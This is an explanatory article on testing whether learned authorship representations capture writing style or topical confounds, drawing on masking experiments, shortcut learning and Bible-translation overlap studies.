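# Testing whether a learned representation captures its intended property or a confound such as topic

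## What is a surrogate task, and why might a model learn the wrong thing from it?

In machine learning, a representation is a function that turns an input, such as a document, into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Researchers train it so that documents with nearby vectors are alike in some property that matters for the job at hand. Often nobody has labels for this intended property, so researchers use a surrogate task, a different task whose labels are easy to get, and hope that a model can solve it only by learning the intended property. But if another attribute is correlated with the intended property in the training data, a model can use that attribute instead to solve the surrogate task, which makes the attribute a confound.

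Writing style is the usual example. Researchers want vectors that capture how a person writes, but they train the model to identify which texts share an author. People tend to return to the same subjects, so a model could match their texts by topic and learn little about style. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) investigated which of the two such a model learns and concluded, with reservations, that it learns style.

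### Style, content and topic

Style is how a writer says something, and content is what the writer says. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, also distinguish content from topic. Two texts have the same content if they are paraphrases of each other, but texts with different content can share a topic. "The bus was late again" and "Once more, the bus failed to arrive on time" have the same content in different styles, while "Buses cost too much in this town" shares only their topic. Style and content often vary together, and Wegmann and colleagues give the example of people who write formally about their careers and casually about their hobbies.

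An annotator can fairly easily mark a sentence as formal or polite. Labelling a person's whole style is harder, because style includes punctuation, capitals, abbreviations, habitual misspellings and much else, and much of it only shows over a long stretch of text. Wang and colleagues judge it too unwieldy for detailed human annotation, which is why earlier work mostly settled for single attributes such as formality or humour. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues report in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* that, despite much searching, nobody has found a fixed set of features that works for every individual. They use a deliberately loose working definition of a style as distinctive patterns in the language of whatever is being studied, such as a person or a group. These patterns may correlate with meaning as long as they do not chiefly measure it.

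Every Reddit comment and Amazon review carries a username, so a researcher can collect millions of texts labelled by author without paying anyone to read them. This approach assumes that "same author" is a fair approximation of "same style". Usernames are also slightly noisy labels for authorship, since one person may run several accounts and several people may share one, but Wang and colleagues assume that both are rare.

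Statisticians ran into the problem of topic long before neural networks. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, studied the Federalist papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Both Hamilton and Madison had a claim to the same twelve. Sentence length couldn't distinguish them, because in the undisputed papers Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Word counts were more promising, but some vary with topic. The rate of "war", for example, depends on whether an essay is about the army or about voting, and Mosteller and Wallace regarded such words as dangerous. They wanted words whose rate barely changes with topic, and found them mostly among what they called the filler words of the language. Their best single discriminator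 was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in a thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve.

Those fillers are function words, such as articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions, which mainly do grammatical work. Content words, such as nouns, main verbs, adjectives and many adverbs, mainly carry subject matter. Mosteller and Wallace took their list of function words from Miller, Newman and Friedman and brought the existing distinction into the study of authorship, where it is still used. The distinction is only approximate. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, cites Mikros and Argiri's finding that in Greek newspaper articles by two authors, four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic.

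### How the training works

An authorship representation maps documents to vectors and is trained so that texts by the same author lie close together. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common example in this research, Universal Authorship Representations (UAR, also known as LUAR). Wang and colleagues chose UAR for their experiments because its network and training method are typical.

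The method is contrastive learning: pull matching pairs together, push the others apart. For each training step the researchers pick 128 authors at random and draw two collections of text by each, 256 collections in all. The network turns each collection into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. Take any one collection, with vector $z_i$. Of the other 255, one is by the same author (call its vector $z_j$) and 254 are by other people. The dot product of two such vectors runs from −1 to 1 and measures their similarity. Training adjusts the network to raise

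$$\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

summed over all 256 collections. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner out of 255 candidates. If all the vectors were equally similar it would be 1/255, and it climbs towards 1 as the two matching vectors come together and the rest move away. The constant $\tau$, the temperature, is 0.01 in UAR. At that setting an extra 0.01 of similarity multiplies a candidate's weight by about 2.7, so training concentrates on near misses, the wrong authors whose vectors sit almost as close as the right one's.

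This formula uses only the texts and who wrote each one, and has no term for style. The individual numbers in a vector also have no assigned meaning, and a vector is informative only through its distance from other vectors.

UAR takes an excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of up to 16 consecutive documents. It passes each excerpt through SBERT, a model that Reimers and Gurevych published in 2019 for placing sentences with similar meanings near one another, and then combines the results into a single vector. Authorship training adjusts all of SBERT, but SBERT has already been trained by then, so the network is good at registering what a text is about before it is trained on any author labels.

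### The data and the score

Rivera Soto and colleagues assembled three bodies of text, and Wang and colleagues reused them:

- Reddit comments, from about a million training authors with at least 100 comments each in the original study. (Wang and colleagues put their own figure at 120,000 in one place and about a million in another.)
- Amazon product reviews, from 135,000 reviewers with at least 100 reviews each, of whom 100,000 served for training and 35,000 for testing.
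- Fan fiction, 278,169 stories by 41,000 authors who write about characters from existing books, films and shows. The 16,456 authors with exactly two stories were the test set.

For Reddit and Amazon, all the test texts are later than the training texts. This makes it harder for a model to rely on passing topics such as the news, but it can still rely on a writer's lasting interests.

Wang and colleagues work with "episodes" rather than single posts. An episode is 16 consecutive comments or reviews by one author or, in fan fiction, 16 consecutive paragraphs of one story. They argue that a writer's style only becomes visible over a fair amount of text, since one sentence will seldom show, for instance, how its author habitually handles numbers. But consecutive posts presumably also reflect whatever the author was busy with at the time, so an episode gives a model more information about topic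 as well as style.

The test is a search. One episode serves as the query, and the model ranks a large set of other episodes, the targets, by their similarity to it. Exactly one target has the same author as the query. If that target comes in at position $r_i$ for query $i$, and there are $M$ queries, the mean reciprocal rank is

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose there are three queries, and the right target ranks 1st for one, 2nd for another and 10th for the last. The reciprocals are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so their mean, the MRR, is about 0.53. Moving the last target from 10th to 5th would add only 0.03, while moving the middle one from 2nd to 1st would add 0.17. The score therefore mostly reflects how often the right target ranks at or very near the top, and it is the same whether the model used style or topic to rank it there.

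### How topic can solve the task

A Reddit user might post only about beekeeping. Each training batch contains two collections of posts from each of 128 authors picked at random from a million, so the beekeeper's two collections are compared with 254 others, hardly any of them by beekeepers. A network that detects words like "hive" and "queen" will place the beekeeper's collections close together and far from the rest, and its training score on them will be close to the maximum. The beekeeper's writing style affects the score only when another beekeeper is in the same batch, which will not happen often.

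Wang's survey gives a similar example of a film reviewer who writes only about action films, and credits the argument to Altakrori and colleagues. A model may associate the reviewer so strongly with action-film vocabulary that it learns nothing about their style that would carry over to another subject. Whether topic vocabulary is enough to identify an author depends on who the other authors in the comparison are. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, use the same contrastive method on scholarly writing, but take each wrong answer from the same academic field as the query, so that field-specific vocabulary no longer identifies the author.

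Rivera Soto and colleagues give a rough indication of how well a model can do on the ordinary data using subject matter alone. Alongside UAR they tested TF-IDF, a word-count vector that gives most weight to words that are frequent in a text and rare elsewhere, as a stand-in for topic. On Amazon reviews, TF-IDF reached an MRR of 0.249, against 0.690 for UAR. Random guessing among the 35,000 reviewers would give about 0.0003, so vocabulary alone does far better than chance there. On Reddit, TF-IDF reached only 0.068, against 0.504 for UAR. The researchers take this larger relative gap as a sign that Reddit users write about more topics and that a model trained on their posts relies less on topic. TF-IDF is an imperfect measure of topic, though, because word counts also reflect stylistic habits, such as a fondness for "whilst" or "gonna".

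Wang and colleagues call content a perfectly legitimate way of telling authors apart in some cases. On a forum with one beekeeper, for example, a post about bees is useful evidence of who wrote it. But topic becomes a confound when someone uses the same vectors to measure style, perhaps to rephrase a sentence in the beekeeper's manner or to recognise the beekeeper on a cookery forum. This is true however well topic identifies authors in the training data. The beekeeper may also write more casually about bees than about tax, in which case style varies with topic, and Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate the two.

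### Finding out which one the model learned

Wang and colleagues decided against using saliency maps to check which words the model responds to. A saliency map scores each word in a text by its contribution to the model's output, so a reader could see whether the high scores fall on "hive" or on "whilst". But these maps aren't guaranteed to be faithful to what the network computes, and even a faithful one needs a person to explain why a given word scored highly. If "gorgeous" scores highly in a review of knitting wool, it may be a word the reviewer favours or one that people often use about wool. Two readers could disagree about which explanation is right, and the map wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

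They instead changed the texts or the training data and measured how performance shifted on average. They accept that this average cannot show which features of a particular text produced a particular match.

Wang and colleagues also compare the average shift with that of SBERT, which has had no authorship training. Researchers widely assume that SBERT captures meaning. In *STEB*, a benchmark of 96 datasets for style representations, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) found that general-purpose models of meaning did consistently badly on stylistic tasks, while a version of UAR was the best of 40 models at retrieving texts by the same author. (In a small side test, it also beat the language model GPT-5.2, with an MRR of 0.878 against 0.634.) Since UAR is built on SBERT, a difference between the two is roughly the effect of training on authors. But Wang and colleagues suspect that SBERT's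 vectors also hold some style, so the comparison can show which model leans further towards style but not how much style either one contains.

Masking replaces content words with a blank token during training to test whether the model can still match authors without them. Controlled rewriting changes one attribute of a text while keeping the others as constant as possible, for example by paraphrasing a query to remove its original style but preserve its meaning. A forced-choice test compares a text with one that shares its style and another that shares its content, and checks which one the representation places closer to it. Transfer tests use the finished vectors for tasks they were not trained on, such as sorting documents by topic or by broad kind of style. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on the finished vectors to predict an attribute, though *Decodability Is Not Validity*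 (2026) warns that predicting a label well does not show what the resulting score measures.

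## Why is high accuracy not evidence that the intended property was learned?

Researchers usually judge a probe or a representation by how accurately it predicts the intended property on new texts. The warning against this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* rests on a short argument. Let $T$ stand for the intended property and $N$ for the confound, and let each be either 0 or 1. $T$ might be 1 if a text is formal, and $N$ might be 1 if it is about work. Now take two scores that a model could give a text:

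$$s_1 = T \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_2 = T + aN$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.6$, the four possible kinds of text score as follows.

| Text | $T$ | $N$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, about a hobby | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual, about work | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Formal, about a hobby | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal, about work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Under $s_2$, no formal text scores below 1 and no casual text scores above 0.6. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here a formal text) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Both scores rank every formal text above every casual one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if someone changes the topic of a casual text from a hobby to work and keeps it just as casual, $s_1$ stays at 0 while $s_2$ rises to 0.6. A reader who thought $s_2$ measured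 formality would conclude that the text had become much more formal.

$s_2$ works perfectly for sorting texts into formal and casual, but it fails as a measurement. AUROC can't detect this failure because it depends only on the order of the scores.

When subject and formality are correlated, the AUROC can be high even if the score depends more on subject than on formality, as it does when $a$ is raised to 1.5. A casual text about work then outranks a formal text about a hobby. But if 90% of formal texts and only 10% of casual texts are about work, such a pair comes up only once in a hundred draws, and the AUROC is still 0.99. If half the texts of each kind were about work, it would be 0.75. *Decodability Is Not Validity* reports the same problem in trained probes. In three of the four settings it examines, probes with statistically equivalent AUROC differed up to several-fold in their sensitivity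 to the confound.

### Why a held-out split does not help

Researchers normally set aside a random part of the data before training and report the model's score on that part. This guards against memorisation, since a model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on the held-out part. But a random split leaves the same correlations in both parts. The beekeeper's held-out posts are about bees too, so a network that matches posts by topic will still score well on them.

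*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three features separate the original pictures equally well: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. High accuracy on any number of pictures with this arrangement therefore could not show which feature the network uses.

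The rule learned depends partly on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. But even copies of one network can learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On held-out data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs that defeat a common shortcut, answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, a difference that could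 not be seen in the held-out scores.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. If the procedure selects models only by that score, an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which one it returns. The paper reports this problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

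Sometimes a model that uses a shortcut scores higher on held-out data than one that doesn't. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor's judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate model for those photographs would use the ink, even though a new patient would have no ink marks. With authorship data, a model that relies on topic could score as well as one that relies on style if both identify authors equally well, and higher if topic identifies them better.

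One remedy is to change the link between author and topic before testing. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) swapped the topics of two groups of authors between training and test. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested on Reddit forums missing from each author's training posts, and the true author appeared among the top eight candidates 68.4% of the time, down from 75.1%. Neither experiment varies how strongly content predicts the label during training, so neither can show how strong that link has to be before a model relies on it.

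### Varying how much content two styles share

*Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied this using English translations of the Bible, which have the same content in different wording. The researchers split each translation into passages of five consecutive verses and trained a classifier to recognise which translation a passage came from. They left out translations that were too easy to recognise, such as those in very archaic language, and translations that nearly duplicated another. The main experiment used the American Standard Version and the Darby translation.

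They measure shared content with an overlap parameter:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

Here $S$ is the style label, which records the translation a text comes from, and $C$ is the identity of the passage. The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the translation before seeing the text, which is 1 bit for two equally common translations. The mutual information $I(C;S)$ is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. The fraction is therefore the share of the uncertainty that knowing the passage removes, and $\alpha$ is the share that remains.

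Suppose there are two translations with five passages each. Two of the passages appear in both translations, and the other three in each translation appear only there. Of the ten texts, four come from shared passages and six from exclusive ones. If a text comes from an exclusive passage, knowing the passage identifies the translation and leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. If the passage is shared, both translations remain equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$ bits, so the mutual information is 0.6 bits and $\alpha = 1 - 0.6/1 = 0.4$. In this design, $\alpha$ is the fraction of each translation's passages that all the translations share, for any number of translations.

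Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, at six levels of overlap and tested each classifier at all six levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds. With two translations, guessing would score 50%.

| Overlap in training | Test 0.0 | Test 0.2 | Test 0.4 | Test 0.6 | Test 0.8 | Test 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9 | 82.2 | 63.8 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
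| 0.2 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.5 | 82.8 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| 0.6 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| 1.0 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 86.7 |

The classifier trained without shared content scores 94.9% on matched data, the best result in the table. Its accuracy drops to 55.3% when every test passage appears in both translations and content therefore predicts nothing. The classifier trained on fully shared content stays between 85.9% and 88.6% throughout.

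A researcher who had only the zero-overlap data would pick the wrong classifier, because the one that learned almost no style scores 94.9% on that test set and the one that learned style scores 87.4%. As with the ink marks, using the shortcut gives a higher held-out score than using the intended property.

The classifier can't have reached 94.9% by memorising which passage belongs to which translation, because no passage appears in both the training and the test data. It must have used a broader cue, and the sampling method suggests that this cue was topic. Liu and colleagues assigned the exclusive passages to translations in sequence. If that sequence follows the order of the Bible, then at zero overlap one translation supplied the first half and the other the second, and a classifier could tell them apart by whether a passage mentions Moses or Jesus.

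Some arithmetic supports this guess. Under this sampling method, a classifier that ignored style and assigned everything in the first half of the Bible to one translation and everything in the second half to the other would score 100% at zero overlap, 80% at 0.2, 60% at 0.4 and 50% from there on, which is close to the table's first row. The score falls this quickly because more overlap also moves the boundary between the two translations' exclusive passages towards the start of the Bible, so splitting at the midpoint misclassifies some of them. If the guess is right, the middle columns exaggerate the harm from weakening the link between content and style alone. The last column doesn't have this problem because it has no exclusive passages.

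Some test sets may also be harder than others, so Liu and colleagues compare classifiers across pairs of overlap levels. For each pair, they take the accuracy of the higher-overlap classifier on the lower-overlap data and subtract the accuracy of the lower-overlap classifier on the higher-overlap data. For levels 0 and 1, the difference is 87.4 − 55.3, or about 32 points. The average over all 15 pairs is 15.4 points. They report that this average is statistically significant, but they treat 45 differences as independent even though these came from only 18 trained classifiers. The gap between the two extremes is clear without a significance test, because repeated runs of those classifiers differed by only about a point.

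The pattern also held with three, four and five translations. With five, the zero-overlap classifier fell from 96.0% on matched data to 52.1% on fully shared content. Random guessing would score 20%, so the classifier had learned a fair amount of style alongside the shortcut, but we can't tell from its held-out score of 96.0% how much it relied on each.

### Whether content remains in the vectors

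Liu and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers' internal vectors still identify the passage. They froze each classifier and took the 256-number vector it computes just before its final decision. They then trained a linear map for each of two translations to bring the vectors for the same passage close together. For each test passage in one translation, they found the nearest neighbour in the other and counted a success if it was the same passage. All the test passages appear in both translations, so only the classifier's training varies.

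The test found the right passage more than 70% of the time after training with no overlap, and the rate fell steadily as overlap increased, to less than 10% with full overlap. The researchers repeated the test on two translations that none of the classifiers had trained on, the English Revised Version and the World Messianic Bible, and found the same trend at slightly lower rates. The classifiers were therefore not just discarding something peculiar to the wording of their training texts.

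All the classifiers began with high retrieval rates because RoBERTa's original training on general text already makes passages easy to tell apart. The rates then gradually separated, and by the twentieth of 50 passes through the data, the full-overlap classifier's rate had dropped below 0.2 while the zero-overlap classifier's was still above 0.8. Both started from the same language model, so the difference came from the training data. Training reduced the content information in the vectors when it was useless for the task and mostly preserved it when it helped.

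Summary statistics of the vectors would have missed this, because they barely change while retrieval falls sharply. For example, a single direction accounts for more than 94% of the variation among the vectors at every level of overlap. The retrieval test is also limited, because it uses only linear maps on one layer. A low score means that content is hard to recover in that way, but some of it could survive in another form or in an earlier layer. A high score shows that content is present but not that the classifier uses it, so the drop from 94.9% to 55.3% is the more direct evidence of a shortcut.

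The experiment covers one kind of text and one model, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Bible translations are an unusual example of style because the translators all follow the same source. It is unclear whether the same amount of overlap would have the same effect on forum posts or with a newer model. Six levels of overlap are also too few to show exactly where a classifier starts to prefer style.

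The parameter $\alpha$ treats two passages as having either the same content or different content, with no degrees of similarity. Two different accounts of the same battle count as no more alike than an account of a battle and a psalm. This makes $\alpha$ easy to control in a parallel corpus but of little use for measuring the confound in ordinary authorship data. Hardly any two Reddit posts are paraphrases of each other, so $\alpha$ would be close to 0 for almost any group of users, even if they all wrote about bees and could not be told apart by topic.

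## What does hiding the topic words show?

Liu and colleagues could vary how much content two styles share because the Bible exists in many parallel translations. Forum posts and reviews have no parallel versions, but a researcher can still weaken the link between author and topic by masking (blanking out) the words that carry the topic. If a model still matches texts by the same author, it must be using something other than those words. It is less clear what this implies about a model trained on ordinary text.

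### Text distortion and POSNoise

Researchers first used masking to improve authorship methods, not to examine them. In *Masking topic-related information to enhance authorship attribution*, Stamatatos (2018) tested text distortion, a set of methods he had introduced a year earlier. The basic version keeps the $k$ most frequent words of English and replaces each remaining word with an asterisk. Another version uses one asterisk per letter, which preserves word length. Both keep the punctuation.

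The difficulty is choosing $k$. As Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, point out, a low value removes words that reflect style and a high value leaves in words that reflect topic. They settled on 170, the point at which style words most outnumber topic words in the list of words to keep. Take this sentence:

> Therefore, some people in Leeds moved their hives before winter.

With $k$ at 170, and a box for each hidden word, text distortion turns it into this:

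> □, some people in □ □ their □ □ □.

"People" stays because it is common, although it is a noun and has some bearing on the subject. "Therefore" and "before" disappear, although they would fit a text on any subject. Halvani and Graner designed POSNoise to avoid both mistakes by choosing words for their grammatical role instead of their frequency. A program first labels each word with its part of speech. POSNoise then replaces nouns, names, main verbs, adjectives, most adverbs and figures with a symbol for their class. It keeps function words, contractions, interjections such as "hmm", all-purpose verbs such as "get" and "take", and linking phrases such as "of course". With the symbols spelled out, the sentence becomes:

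> Therefore, some [noun] in [name] [verb] their [noun] before [noun].

Halvani and Graner tested both kinds of masking on authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. They used six verification methods and seven collections of English text. POSNoise gave higher accuracy than text distortion in 34 of the 42 combinations, by up to 10 percentage points. Compared with no masking, POSNoise lowered accuracy in more than half of the combinations, mostly for the four methods that work on sequences of characters. But it raised accuracy in 11 of the 14 combinations involving the two methods that count frequent words.

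A fall like this could mean that the method lost a topic cue it should never have used, or that it lost part of the writer's style. The results are easier to interpret when an author's known texts and the disputed text are on different topics, because topic then cannot help the method and may mislead it. Wang's survey reports that text distortion raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% across topics in a collection of Guardian columns, and from 39.4% to 58.9% across genres. On news stories about a single topic, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

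### Training UAR on masked text

Wang and colleagues examined a learned representation, UAR, by training it on masked versions of the Reddit, Amazon and fan-fiction texts and comparing it with UAR trained on the same texts unmasked. Their masking scheme, PertLE ("Perturbing Linguistic Expressions"), selects words by part of speech, as POSNoise does. Part of speech separates content words from function words only roughly. For example, "happily" and "instead" are both adverbs, but only "happily" carries much information about the topic. They therefore masked at several levels.

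| Level | Words hidden | The example sentence | Share of tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grande | Nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs | □, some □ in □ □ their □ before □. | 42.5% to 44.5% |
| Lite | Nouns, including names | Therefore, some □ in □ moved their □ before □. | 14.7% to 18.6% |
| Xtra-Lite | Names only | Therefore, some people in □ moved their hives before winter. | About 5% |

The ranges cover the three sources. Wang and colleagues used Xtra-Lite only on fan fiction, where about 35% of nouns are names, and the 5% follows from that figure. Grande is cruder than POSNoise because it hides all adverbs, including "therefore", and uses the same blank for every class of word. But the researchers were surprised to get very similar results when they gave each part of speech its own made-up word instead, so knowing the class of a hidden word apparently helps this network little.

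For each source and each level, they trained three networks independently and averaged their MRR. The three scores rarely differed by much (the standard deviation was never above 0.014). They tested every network on the same unmasked text, drawn from all three sources.

The Lite networks scored close to the unmasked ones throughout, and the Grande networks usually scored somewhat lower. The differences between masking levels were larger than the variation between runs would explain in every pairing of training and test source except one of the nine, training on Amazon and testing on fan fiction. Wang and colleagues call these differences relatively minor and find this surprising, because Grande hides nearly half of the training text.

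Fan fiction gave different results. Networks trained on it did better on all three test sources when the researchers hid the nouns. The researchers suspected that the cause was character and place names, which make up a larger share of nouns in fan fiction than on Reddit (22%) or Amazon (20%). To check, they introduced Xtra-Lite, which hides only the names. It beat both no masking and Grande on all three test sources, and beat Lite on two of them. The network trained on full stories had presumably been matching authors by the characters they wrote about, which doesn't help with product reviews.

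### Masking by rarity

Part-of-speech labels are slow to compute, and many languages have no good software for them. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with TF-IDF scores, which need only word counts. In its usual form, the score of word $w$ in document $d$ is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in that document, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents. If "hive" occurs 8 times in one of them and appears in only 10 documents altogether, its score there is $8 \times \log 100$, or about 37. If "the" occurs 60 times in the same document but appears in all 1,000, its score is $60 \times \log 1$, which is 0. High scores therefore tend to pick out the words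 that make a document's subject distinctive.

The researchers hid the highest-scoring words in each document, choosing the number so that the share hidden matched that of either Lite or Grande. They also added posts from Weibo, a mainly Chinese social media platform, using a version of UAR built on a Chinese language model. The table gives the MRR, again averaged over three networks, with a standard deviation of at most 0.011.

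| Trained on | Tested on | No masking | Light masking | Heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 0.360 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Reddit | Amazon | 0.452 | 0.459 | 0.460 |
| Reddit | Fan fiction | 0.258 | 0.267 | 0.253 |
| Amazon | Reddit | 0.123 | 0.142 | 0.144 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.615 |
| Amazon | Fan fiction | 0.219 | 0.257 | 0.252 |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 0.069 | 0.085 | 0.040 |
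| Fan fiction | Amazon | 0.205 | 0.277 | 0.104 |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Weibo | Weibo | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.434 |

For networks trained on Reddit or Amazon, hiding about 44% of the words lowers the score by at most 0.021, and in three of the six rows the score rises. Wang and colleagues conclude that heavy masking generally makes the network only slightly worse. That conclusion fits those six rows but not the last four. The fan-fiction network's score falls 29% on its own source, from 0.434 to 0.306, and halves on Amazon reviews. The Weibo network's score falls 22%, from 0.559 to 0.434.

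The researchers limit their overall conclusion to large training collections, so the result for fan fiction, the smallest of the four, would not count against it. It is less clear that the same applies to Weibo, which has about 94,000 training authors, compared with Amazon's 100,000. The researchers may have hidden the wrong share of words in the Chinese text, since they used the average of the three English figures instead of measuring the share of content words in Chinese. Whatever the cause, the claim that these networks hardly need topical vocabulary rests mainly on two English sources.

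The fan-fiction rows also show that which words are hidden matters as much as how many. When the researchers hid the top-scoring 15% of words in training, the network's score on Amazon reviews rose from 0.205 to 0.277, but when they hid 43%, it fell to 0.104. Training on the most distinctive words, many of them presumably names, hurt the network's performance on the reviews, while training on the next 28% helped.

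### What a near tie implies about the full-text model

For Reddit and Amazon, then, a network trained without most topic words does about as well as one trained with them. When Wang and colleagues report the experiment, they say it illustrates that the network is capable of using style. In their closing discussion they go further and suggest that the representations are "largely invariant to the presence of content words". The experiment supports the first claim much better, because the masked and full-text networks are different models, and showing that the masked network can rely on style does not show what the full-text network uses.

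Suppose Ann always writes "whilst" and posts only about bees, and Ben always writes "while" and posts only about trains. A model is given a post by one of them and has to pick which of two other posts has the same author. If a researcher masks the topic words during training, the model can learn only the difference between "whilst" and "while", and it gets every case right. A model trained on the full text also gets every case right, but it might have learned to compare the conjunctions, the topics, or a combination of both. The two models' equal accuracy doesn't show which.

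The researcher should leave the full-text model unchanged and hide words from it at test time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get 50%.

| What the full-text model compares | Nothing hidden | Topic words hidden | Conjunctions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions only | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Subjects only | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Both, added together | 100 | 100 | 100 |

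Each kind of model now produces a different pattern of results. The model that adds both kinds of match never fails, because either cue alone is enough. To learn which cue it weighs more heavily, the researcher would need posts in which the cues conflict, such as one by Ann about trains.

Real authorship data can come close to this case. Zhu and Jurgens (2021) trained a network to decide whether two sets of Amazon reviews had the same author. According to Wang's survey, masking every content word lowered its F1 by 0.045, to 0.786, so its F1 on the full text must have been about 0.831. (F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, on a scale from 0 to 1.) A model that saw only the content words reached 0.795. Each test correctly shows that the words it kept are nearly enough to identify an author, but neither shows how much the full-text model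 relied on those words. The survey also cites Sari and colleagues, who compared eight novelists and found no significant difference between a model limited to content words and a model limited to function words.

### The missing test and its control

The equivalent test for UAR would run the usual search with masked queries and targets, using the network trained on full Reddit text. Wang and colleagues did not run this test. If someone did and the MRR fell from 0.36 to 0.20, that alone would not show that the network depends on topic. Grande hides about 44% of the tokens, and any method will probably do worse with little more than half the text. The masked text would also contain long runs of blanks, which were absent from the network's authorship training.

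The test therefore needs a control in which the researcher hides the same number of randomly chosen words in each text. If the MRR also fell to 0.21 in the control, the loss would mostly come from missing text and unfamiliar blanks. If it fell only to 0.32, most of the loss would come from losing content words specifically.

Random masking affects topic and style differently. Topic words tend to recur, so if "hive" occurs ten times in an episode and 44% of the words disappear at random, five or six mentions will usually be left and the subject will still be obvious. But random masking also removes 44% of the function words, most of which Grande would leave in place. A network that used only function words should therefore lose more under random masking than under Grande, and the reverse should hold for a network that used only topic. Deliberately hiding an equal number of function words would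 sharpen the contrast, though some texts may not contain enough of them.

A control that hides random words would be just as useful during training. In the TF-IDF table, hiding 44% of the training words improved the Amazon-trained network's score on Reddit from 0.123 to 0.144, and on fan fiction from 0.219 to 0.252. Wang and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that, without content words, the network had to learn other features of authorship, which carried over better. If so, the network trained on full reviews had learned those features less well, which suggests that it relied on product vocabulary to some extent. That counts against the view that content words hardly matter to it. But hiding random words during training is also a common way to keep a network from relying too much on any one cue, so a network trained that way might have improved too. Without that comparison,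 we can't tell how much of the gain came from hiding topic. The same control would show how much of the loss on fan fiction and Weibo came from having less text to learn from.

### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

When a network is trained on masked text and tested on full text, the test includes words that were absent from its authorship training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large fall in the score is then impossible to interpret, because this mismatch could have caused it. They argue that the mismatch doesn't matter if the score stays about the same, since the network has done well despite it.

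Training on masked text and testing on unmasked text handicaps the network, but the mismatch could also help it. UAR starts from SBERT, and training on masked text may not have removed SBERT's ability to recognise similar meanings. The network could therefore still match some unmasked test episodes by subject. Testing it on masked text would rule this out and would be a cleaner way to show that style is enough.

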